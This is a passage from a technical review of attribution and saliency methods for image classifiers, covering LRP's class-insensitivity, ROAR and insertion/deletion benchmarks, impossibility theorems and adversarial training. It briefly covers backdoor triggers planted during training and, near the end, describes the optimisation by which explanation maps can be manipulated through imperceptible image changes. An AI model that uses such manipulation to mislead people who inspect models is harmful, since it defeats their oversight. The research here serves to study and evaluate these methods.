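They then compared the finished maps. When they explained a random class instead of the correct one, the maps from the converging methods hardly changed, with a structural similarity very close to 1. Maps from the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same. Randomising the network's weights from the top down separated the methods into the same two groups. LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and PatternAttribution failed, along with DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and RectGrad.

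DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and RectGrad need a different explanation. They block parts of the returning signal based on its own values, so their backward pass is not a fixed product of matrices. PatternAttribution is also only partly explained, because its matrices can contain negative entries and Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must converge. They had a better argument that PatternNet converges, since multiplying by the covariance matrix pulls every pattern toward the direction in which the data vary most. With the covariance matrix from the distractor example, two units with weights (1, −1) and (0, 1), 135 degrees apart, get the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1), only 45 degrees apart. Converging to one signal direction might even be desirable for PatternNet, as Sixt and colleagues concede, but it would still make the map useless for comparing classes.

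DeepLIFT escaped because it lets positive and negative relevance mix. It keeps the two kinds in separate accounts, r⁺ and r⁻, but the positive account of a lower layer receives

(W⁺)ᵀ r⁺ + (W⁻)ᵀ r⁻

for the inputs that rose above their baseline. W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights. The second term lets evidence against a unit that opposes the class count in favour of the class. Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, so that each account used only weights of its own sign, and the altered DeepLIFT converged like the others. This is the best evidence in the paper that discarding the interplay of signs causes the failure, since they changed only the suspected cause.

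The common setting α = 2, β = 1 keeps some negative relevance but still converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence on VGG-16 was weaker, but the maps were noisier. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on the network CaffeNet, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Convergence may partly explain this stability, since a map that the upper layers can hardly influence will look stable.

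Sixt and colleagues suggest that so few people had noticed the class-insensitivity because they can always blame the network for a strange map, and because most test images contain a single object. They also acknowledge that the fault may not matter for some uses. For example, researchers had applied LRP-α1β0 to brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, where local features predict the disease and the image contains little evidence for anything else.

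### Mixed rules

LRP's defenders can reply that a single rule should rarely be used throughout a network. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) explains that the z-rule usually gives noisy maps when applied to the whole network, so people generally keep it for the upper layers. A typical mixture uses the z-rule or ε-rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* cites a recommendation of this mixture as best practice, and *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses it on microscope images of tissue. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), a study of networks that rely on spurious features, uses three rules: the ε-rule near the output, the γ-rule in the middle and the zᴮ-rule near the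 pixels. According to *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), such mixtures work well for image networks, while the ε-rule alone works well for text.

The idea is sensible because the upper layers decide between classes, and the z-rule preserves signs there. Sixt and colleagues found that it solves only part of the problem. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, the mixed maps changed when the weights were random, but the convergence began as soon as the backward pass reached the convolutional layers. The upper layers could make one region of the map brighter than another, but they could not change which details stood out within a region. A mixed map therefore resembles Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a coarse class-specific map by fine detail that has little to do with the class.

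On ResNet-50, the mixture did not help even with regions. This network has only one fully connected layer and averages over all positions just before it, so every position starts with the same relevance vector. The last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, which is small enough for a few overlapping filters to connect most of its positions.

The other common repair is to subtract one map from another. Sixt and colleagues say that contrastive Excitation Backprop increases class sensitivity but leaves the convergence in place. They are right, but results on the pointing game show that the small remaining difference can be informative. In the three-layer example, the maps (14, 13) and (13, 14) look alike, yet their difference, (1, −1), identifies the starting unit. The relative size of this difference falls by two-thirds with each layer, so subtraction works only while the difference is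 still large enough to use.

### Perturbation tests

Defenders also point to tests that alter the highest-scoring pixels. Montavon and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which LRP's maps supported the classification better than its rivals' maps did. Binder and colleagues later found that several versions of LRP beat raw gradients in a test that blurred the top-ranked regions.

These results are useful evidence that the highlighted pixels matter to the network. They provide little evidence for or against class-insensitivity, because blurring the only object in a photograph lowers the score of its class whichever class the map was meant to explain. A stricter test would use photographs with both a cat and a dog, and check whether altering the top pixels for "cat" lowers the cat's logit more than the dog's, and the reverse for "dog". A method that returns the same map for both classes could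 not pass both checks.

### Maps as information instead of scores

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) defend these maps on different grounds in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that the maps show the input information a network uses in a decision, and that people have misread them as importance scores.

Zheng and colleagues group guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor Decomposition as "negative filtering rules". Each removes terms from the backward pass, which makes the returning signal more similar to the activations of the layer it reaches. This similarity then increases at each layer below, until the map resembles the image. They prove the first step for one hidden layer of random weights, which extends the earlier result on image recovery to more methods. They prove the second for units whose weight vectors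 are equally long and at right angles to each other. This condition nearly holds in random networks, but less so in trained ones.

Their measurements on VGG-16 fit this account. They switched the layers from the true derivative to a filtering rule one at a time, starting at the top. The map's cosine similarity to the image rose with each layer, and much further with random weights than with trained ones. In trained networks, background such as leaves and branches dropped out because it did not activate units in the higher layers. The maps can therefore show what a network has filtered out by a given depth. In one example, the network labelled a magnifying glass as a bathtub, and the maps showed colour and background fading through the layers while a drain became more prominent.

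Zheng and colleagues also argue that their account predicts more than the rank-1 theorem does. They reason that if the later layers could only rescale a map, any change to the upper weights should change nothing but its scale. But when they deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, much of the map's content disappeared. This shows that the maps can respond to drastic changes, but it is weaker as a refutation of the theorem. Deleting most of the weights leaves matrices that are mostly zeros, whose columns may have no inputs in common, and the theorem does not cover chains that tend toward such matrices.

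For the claim about information, the most direct test fed the map back into the network as if it were a photograph. Zheng and colleagues used guided backpropagation on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. They compared how much each unit in the last hidden layer contributed to the predicted class before and after the swap:

sufficiency = 1 − Σ |new contribution − old contribution| ÷ Σ |old contribution|

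If the contributions change from 4 and 2 to 3 and 2, the result is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The images fell into two groups, one above zero and one below. Predictions in the upper group were more often correct, so the map seems to contain something the network can use. The test was repeated with four kinds of backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training. The maps highlighted the trigger each time, but for two kinds the map alone did not reproduce the original contributions.

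However, the theory the experiment is meant to support implies that a map resembling the image should often work as a substitute for it. Images with a clear outline may also be easier to classify and copy. To show that the map contains the information behind this particular decision, the experiment would need to feed in the map for another class, or the output of an edge detector, and find that these do worse. The test used only guided backpropagation, so it does not directly support the same reading of LRP.

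Bach and colleagues defined relevance as a contribution to the output, positive if it supported the class and negative if it counted against it. Deep Taylor Decomposition was designed to divide the output among the pixels. Users who took the numbers in the maps as scores were following these definitions, so it is not quite fair to say they misread them.

Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues counts against their own wording. They tested Binder and colleagues' suggestion that strong activations explain why the maps survive randomisation by starting the backward pass from only the strongest 10% of a layer's active units, and then from only the weakest 10%. The two maps differed for lower layers but became the same for higher layers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that activation strength does not explain the maps' survival. But because two sets of units with no overlap produced the same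 map, the map cannot show which set the network relied on. It shows what information reached the upper layers, and the network may have used that information for the class, against it, or not at all.

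## 2018–2026: Testing whether gradient maps find the inputs a network uses

The most direct way to check a map is to change the pixels it ranks highest and see how the output changes. In a deletion test, the tester removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest, usually by turning them black, and plots the probability of the class after each step. If the map is good, the probability falls quickly, so the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. A good map makes the probability rise quickly, so the area is large.

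The two tests can disagree when some of the evidence is redundant. Take a small network that adds a third input to an earlier example of saturation:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.2x₃

At (1, 1, 1), y is 1.2. Either x₁ or x₂ alone is enough to supply 1 of this, and x₃ adds the other 0.2. The raw gradient is (0, 0, 0.2), so it ranks x₃ first and ties the other two. The table gives the output after each step for only three distinct orders, because swapping x₁ and x₂ changes nothing.

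| Order | Deletion | Average (lower is better) | Insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.47 | 1, 1, 1.2 | 1.07 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1.2, 1, 0 | 0.73 | 1, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.13 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ (raw gradient) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.87 |

An order scores best on deletion when x₁ and x₂ are together at the top, because the output collapses only when both are gone. Insertion scores are better when the two are separated, because the second adds nothing once the first is in place. The order that scores best on insertion does worse on deletion than the raw gradient.

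### Removing pixels and retraining

Both tests also give the network images unlike any in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images evidently still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like them.

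Their benchmark, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), therefore trains a new network after each removal. The procedure is:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a network of the same design from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

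A good ranking should make accuracy fall sharply. Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes), training five networks for each condition. They compared each method with two controls, a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

| Ranking | Result compared with a random ranking |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation | Worse on every dataset and at every fraction |
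| The same three, with each score squared | Slightly better |
| SmoothGrad | No better, although it costs 15 times as much to compute |
| SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad | Far better |

The three basic methods also did no better than the edge detector. At 90% removal, the best and worst of them were only about four to five percentage points apart on each dataset.

The raw gradient narrowly beat a random ranking when it was squared (second row), although people often quote the first row as proof that gradients are worse than guessing. In the first row, Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed gradient, so a pixel with a gradient of −5 came below one with a gradient of 0. Squaring puts the −5 near the top and gives the same order as taking the absolute value, which is how Simonyan and colleagues made their maps in 2013.

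Like SmoothGrad, the two successful variants compute gradients for several noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages these gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel's gradients are 4, −4, 4 and −4, SmoothGrad gives it 0 and both variants give it 16. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 1, SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared give it 1, but VarGrad gives it 0, because it measures only how much the gradient varies. In a linear model the gradient never changes, so VarGrad would give every input a score of zero, however much the model relied on it. This makes its good performance surprising. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both variants tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels, but they left explaining the improvement to future work.

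### What ROAR rewards

One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a missing object. A method can then do well on ROAR by producing smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM, which makes smooth maps, had slightly beaten the paper's own method, but blurring that method's maps removed the difference. With integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR toward blurry maps.

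In ROAR, the positions of the removed pixels can reveal the class. Suppose a method finds exactly the pixels that form a handwritten 7, and ROAR replaces them all with one colour. If that colour differs from the background, the image still shows a 7, and the new network can learn to recognise it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* mentions this flaw. The flaw could lower the score of guided backpropagation in particular, because that method's brightest pixels trace outlines.

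A more basic objection is that ROAR never tests the network the attributions were meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines, points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so it indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either those pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. In the second case, accuracy should drop sharply at some larger fraction of removed pixels, when none of the remaining pixels carry that information.

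This reply is more convincing when accuracy falls than when it doesn't. Suppose a network recognises cats by their ears, although whiskers would work equally well. A faithful map ranks the ears first. After ROAR removes them, the new network learns to use whiskers, and accuracy stays high. Accuracy falls once the whiskers are removed too, which shows that ears and whiskers carried the same information, but not which of them the original network used.

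Hooker and colleagues found the same gap between testing with and without retraining in the artificial data they used to validate ROAR. Each example has 16 inputs, all of which contain a distractor but only four of which contain the signal. They treated a ranking that puts the 12 inputs without signal first as the worst possible. Without retraining, removing those 12 quickly ruined a linear model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative inputs. They concluded that the test without retraining had given a misleading result.

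But a linear model uses inputs without signal to cancel the distractor, as in the earlier example where the weights (1, −1) recover s from (s + d, d). The deletion test correctly showed that the original model depended on the 12 inputs, and ROAR correctly showed where the data hold information about the label. Deleting inputs without retraining is closer to a test of faithfulness, but it gives the network unfamiliar images. ROAR removes that problem by retraining the network, so it no longer tests which inputs the original network uses.

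### Networks with known answers

Researchers cannot be sure which features a network learns to use, even when they design the training images. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the central objects, so the researchers set the weights of their test networks by hand.

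Their main network decides which of several colours covers the most pixels. Its early layers detect each colour exactly, and later layers count the detections. The basic part recognises a whole number N and consists only of ReLUs:

step(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

detect(x, N) = ReLU(step(x, N − 1) − step(x, N))

For whole numbers, step(x, i) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so detect(x, N) is 1 only when x equals N. Three detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour. Each pixel of the chosen colour raises that colour's logit by the same amount, and pixels of competing colours lower its softmax probability, so the true attribution is known, including its sign.

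Zhang and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well its map matched the truth, and counted 0.5 or higher as a pass. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the real background colour, a dark grey with a value of 20 out of 255 in each channel, but failed with the usual black baseline, which is only slightly darker. DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong.

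A network like this is a poor test of raw gradients. The function detect(x, N) rises linearly from 0 at x = N − 1 to 1 at x = N, then falls linearly back to 0 at x = N + 1. Every pixel the network counts therefore sits at the peak, where the slope changes from 1 to −1 and the derivative is undefined. The gradient that software returns there depends on how it treats a ReLU whose input is exactly zero.

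Zhang and colleagues also checked three tests that alter the image to evaluate attribution methods. They built a second version of the network that behaves unpredictably when it meets an unknown colour, to imitate a trained network given a strange image. They then ranked the attribution methods by the ground truth and by each test, and computed how well each test's ranking correlated with the true one. The third test, Sensitivity-N, compares the total score of random sets of pixels with the effect of removing them.

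| Test | Network ignores unknown colours | Network reacts unpredictably to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When the hand-built colour counter reacted unpredictably to strange images, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to which methods were right. Even in the easier case, its correlation with the truth was only 0.42. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a colour counter is very different from a photograph classifier, and real networks may react to strange images more or less unpredictably than it did. Still, the insertion test's poor performance here is a reason to trust it less on networks where the right answer is unknown.

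### Image grids

Another approach keeps a trained network and controls which parts of the image can reach the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), arranged four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid. In the grid pointing game, which they took from earlier work, each photograph belongs to a different class, and the score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the class being explained. A map with evenly spread attribution would score 0.25.

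On VGG11 and ResNet18, pixel-level gradient-based maps did poorly. Positive attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. However, a network that sees the whole grid may use evidence from the wrong photograph. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the second dog affected the logit for the first breed, so a map that marked both dogs may have been faithful.

To rule this out, Rao and colleagues created DiFull, a version of the network in which each photograph passes through separately and has its own classifier at the end. The other three photographs then cannot affect the logit, so any attribution to them is certainly wrong. The gradient-based methods, including guided backpropagation, were now nearly perfect because an input with no connection to the logit has a gradient of exactly zero. Grad-CAM did worse here than on the pointing game. The grid contained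 a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner, and Grad-CAM marked both because it averages its gradients over all positions.

DiFull is the only test here whose right answer is beyond dispute, and gradients pass it. But it is easy to pass, since an edge detector confined to the right photograph would also score perfectly. As Rao and colleagues note, DiFull does not measure whether the attribution within that photograph is correct.

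Their other experiments suggest that the low scores on the pointing game came partly from comparing methods at different depths. Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network, which is a much easier task. Gradient × input and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the same layer. Blurring the pixel-level maps also helped a lot. On VGG11, integrated gradients with a strong blur beat Grad-CAM while still explaining the whole network. When gradient × input is added up over an area, the random positive and negative scores cancel, leaving the area's net contribution.

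Blurring did not help gradient × input on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which centres the values entering a layer on zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. To test this, they added batch normalisation to VGG11, and blurring no longer helped there either.

### The impossibility theorem

Tests on particular networks always leave open the possibility that a method works elsewhere. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, instead proved a limit on what anyone can infer from certain attributions. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

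- They are complete. The baseline may be one reference input or a whole distribution of them, whose outputs are then averaged.
- They are linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over all combinations of the others.

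The question concerns how the output behaves as one feature moves within a distance δ of its present value. A user who sees only the attributions has to decide between two descriptions of that behaviour, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when it is true, each for the least favourable model that fits the description. The theorem states that

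specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing. This holds when some of the baseline lies further than δ from the input and the class of possible models is flexible enough to vary freely outside that range, as moderately sized ReLU networks are.

Two functions of one input show how the proof works:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1)

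g(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5)

The functions f and g are both 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 2. With only one feature, every complete method must give x a score of 1 for both functions. But near x = 2, raising x raises f and lowers g. Their total changes are still equal because the functions curve differently between the baseline and the input. A flexible class of models always contains such pairs.

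Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower some feature. The other is checking for spurious features, such as whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. In both cases the user cannot be sure of doing better than chance. A positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect on the output.

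The raw gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the example, the gradients at x = 2 are 1 and −1, which distinguishes f from g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if a change is small enough for the slope to describe it, the gradient can perfectly separate models that respond to a feature from models that barely do. They also prove that complete and linear methods fail at this same task. This is the clearest formal support for the raw gradient in the literature, but it covers only small changes.

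Sarpong and Commey cite this proof for their broader claim that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. But SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can conclude from those two properties. The theorem also describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the attributions predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance. On simple tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input) could do better. On images, no method, including the gradient, did noticeably better than chance.

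That last result is a problem for defenders of the gradient, because changing one pixel by a tenth of its range seems small enough for a gradient to predict the effect. Rounding may partly explain the result, since one pixel affects the output so little. When the researchers tried much smaller changes, the computed output sometimes did not change at all. They recommend that anyone with a specific question skip attributions and run the model many times on altered inputs.

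### Current benchmarks

The raw gradient now usually ranks at or near the bottom on deletion and insertion tests. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) compared nine methods on four networks using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The networks included ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a series of patches. Their score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better.

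| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.325 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.254 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and records which ones leave the class score high. Ra-NEM, the paper's own method, trains a second network to produce maps that do well on this score, so its high results are less surprising.

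The raw gradient came last on VGG16 and ConvNeXt, and second to last on the other two networks. It tied with integrated gradients on ResNet50 but scored less than half as much on ConvNeXt. Møller and colleagues repeat Muzellec and colleagues' explanation that pooling spoils the gradients of convolutional networks. Max-pooling cannot be the full explanation, because ResNet50 and VGG16 use it and ConvNeXt does not.

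The gradient did better on other measures. When the image changed slightly, its maps changed less than those of integrated gradients on three of the four networks, although on ConvNeXt they changed more than those of any other method. The gradient also passed the parameter randomisation test, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.14, and was about 1,600 times as fast as RISE.

The choice of filler for missing pixels can reverse a ranking. In the main scores from Møller and colleagues, which use a blurred image for insertion and black for deletion, integrated gradients scored higher than RISE on ConvNeXt (0.332 to 0.253). When they used the same filler for both curves, RISE scored higher with noise (0.266 to 0.138), black (0.267 to 0.191) and blur (0.198 to 0.160). Scores also differ from one paper to another. Møller and colleagues used Muzellec and colleagues' version of the score and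 got 0.396 for raw gradients on ResNet50, more than twice the 0.18 that Muzellec and colleagues had reported.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, report insertion and deletion separately, after dividing each photograph into 64 regions. They tested two versions of ResNet-101, one trained in the usual way on labelled photographs and one from CLIP, a system trained to match images with captions. These are their results for photographs that the networks classified correctly:

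| Method | CLIP, insertion | CLIP, deletion | Standard, insertion | Standard, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.339 | 0.210 | 0.466 | 0.375 |
| IGOS++ | 0.259 | 0.193 | 0.484 | 0.356 |
| RISE | 0.450 | 0.111 | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| Greedy search | 0.668 | 0.046 | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| Greedy search with CoPAIR | 0.704 | 0.075 | 0.839 | 0.145 |

On the CLIP network, the raw gradient does better on insertion but worse on deletion than IGOS++, which optimises a mask for each image. Greedy search repeatedly adds the region that raises the class score most. CoPAIR starts this search from a better set of regions, which improves the insertion result but worsens the deletion result. Similarly, in the three-input network, the best order for insertion did badly on deletion.

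The gap between the gradient and the search methods is large on both measures, partly because of how the methods work. Greedy search runs the network about 4,000 times per photograph on partly hidden images, which is nearly the same operation used in the tests. The raw gradient comes from a single backward pass on the intact image, which doesn't measure how the network would respond with half of the picture missing.

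## 2019–2026: Whether the fault lies in the gradient or in the network

Defenders of the raw gradient can blame its poor benchmark results on the network. The gradient is exact for very small changes to the input, so a speckled map may correctly describe a network that is sensitive to scattered pixels. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, point out that if a network is unstable, any faithful explanation of it must be unstable too. Researchers can test this defence by computing raw gradients for a network trained differently. If those gradients are clean, at least some of the original noise came from the network.

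### Training against small changes

Adversarial training changes the images during training. For each one, the software searches within a small distance ε for the change δ that increases the loss (the training error) most, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with δ no larger than ε

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice. The researchers had only clipped and rescaled the values for display. They also changed images step by step in the direction that raised the loss. The results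 looked like noisy copies of the originals for ordinary networks, but often like another class for adversarially trained ones.

Tsipras and colleagues explain the difference with an artificial problem. The label y is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, while each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. Each weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and has the right sign 99.9% of the time. To get the highest accuracy, a classifier should therefore average the weak features. Its gradient is correctly spread over 10,000 inputs, because the classifier relies on all of them.

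An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label reverses their average, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses the strong feature instead. This classifier is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, and its gradient is concentrated on that one input. In this problem, the two gradients differ because the classifiers rely on different features.

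Real data can behave similarly. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens, ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, but adversarial training did not. A linear classifier's weights are its gradient, so the extra detail in the gradient comes from the classifier itself. The evidence is weaker for deep networks, and they describe their gradient experiments as only exploratory.

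### Robustness and resemblance

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how closely a gradient map resembles its image. For an image x and a gradient g, they define alignment as

|x · g| ÷ ‖g‖

For a linear classifier with two classes and no bias, this is also the distance from x to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. If x is (3, 4), that point is 5 away when the weights are (3, 4), but only 3 away when they are (1, 0). A linear classifier is therefore hardest to fool on an image that looks like its weights.

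Etmann and colleagues tested the connection between robustness and alignment in deep networks. They trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and seven on ImageNet, varying the strength of a penalty on large loss gradients, which makes networks harder to fool. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, although it levelled off on digits. Within a single network, the two were correlated across images on digits, but there was no visible correlation on ImageNet. A clean map for one photograph therefore does not show that the network's answer for that photograph is hard to change.

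They also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. Where the image is black, x is zero, so the product x · g is zero whatever the gradient is there. Alignment also changes if the same image is stored with different numbers for black and white.

### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues tested whether pixels with larger gradients, by absolute value, are more relevant to a prediction than pixels with smaller ones. Their test, DiffROAR, adapts the remove-and-retrain benchmark ROAR. It keeps either the top k% or the bottom k% of each image's pixels, blacks out the rest, and trains a new network on each version:

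DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

If new networks reach 60% accuracy from the top fifth of the pixels and 65% from the bottom fifth, the score is −5 points. A random ranking scores about zero.

On ordinary residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Ordinary fully connected networks had positive scores on photographs of house numbers, but on Fashion-MNIST their gradients ranked pixels no better than chance. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and training against larger changes raised the scores further. With k at 20%, three other convolutional networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training and about 15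 after adversarial training.

Like ROAR, DiffROAR tests new networks instead of the one that produced the maps, so Shah and colleagues repeated the test without retraining. The residual networks showed the same pattern, which means the result for ordinary residual networks is not just a product of retraining. With fully connected networks, however, the ordinary gradients passed too. Some of the advantage of adversarial training may still come from ROAR's bias toward maps that mark whole objects.

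### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST so that they would know the right answer in advance. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains the same line pattern whatever the class. The digit appears in the top or bottom block at random.

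Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block almost never changed their predictions. Yet gradients highlighted both blocks in the ordinary networks and only the digit in the adversarially trained ones.

Shah and colleagues propose that ordinary gradients suffer from feature leakage: they highlight places where the evidence appears in other images. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on images with the digit always in the top block, and the gradients highlighted only that block. They also ruled out leftovers from the random initial weights as the cause, because the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and unrelated to them.

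A simplified version of the data shows how leakage can arise. Suppose there are ten inputs, one of the first five is 1 or −1 according to the label, and the rest are zero. A classifier can add up the first five:

S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

If x₃ is 1 and every other input is 0, the gradient is 1 for each of the first five, although only x₃ contains evidence. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can behave like this even when it separates the classes by the largest possible margin. Its gradient is equally large wherever the evidence could have been and zero elsewhere.

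The gradient still measures sensitivity correctly, because raising x₁ would raise the score just as much as raising x₃. Multiplying by the input would give the right contributions here, since the empty positions are zero. But in BlockMNIST the null block is not empty, and integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad also leaked. So did occlusion, which covers patches of the image and measures the effect. This suggests that the null block may really affect the networks' scores, which can change a good deal without changing the predicted class.

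Adversarial training can prevent leakage by making a network ignore small values. Consider replacing each xᵢ in the sum with

ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.5)

which is zero between −0.5 and 0.5. When only x₃ is 1, the gradient is now 1 for x₃ and 0 for the others. If an attacker lowers every input by 0.35, the original score falls from 1 to −0.75 and the classifier gets the label wrong. The new score falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and stays positive. Shah and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network on this data did highlight only the input with the evidence, but they leave explaining how training achieves this in larger networks to future work.

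They accept that leakage seems natural in hindsight, because the gradient describes what could change the output. But they object that people read a bright null block as part of the reason for the prediction. BlockMNIST therefore supports the defence of the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, but also shows why it can mislead as an attribution.

### Curvature and manipulated maps

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that someone can choose what a map will display. They started with an image x and a target map t, taken from another image. They then adjusted a copy x′ to reduce

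‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where h is the explanation method, f is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term pulls the map toward the target and the second keeps the output the same.

Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated attribution maps by altering 100 images for each of six methods on VGG-16: raw gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. The changes to the images were barely visible, every classification stayed the same, and the outputs typically moved by about a thousandth. In one case, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat, and in another, the map spelled out a message saying that it had been manipulated. The masked methods were also vulnerable, despite their cleaner maps.

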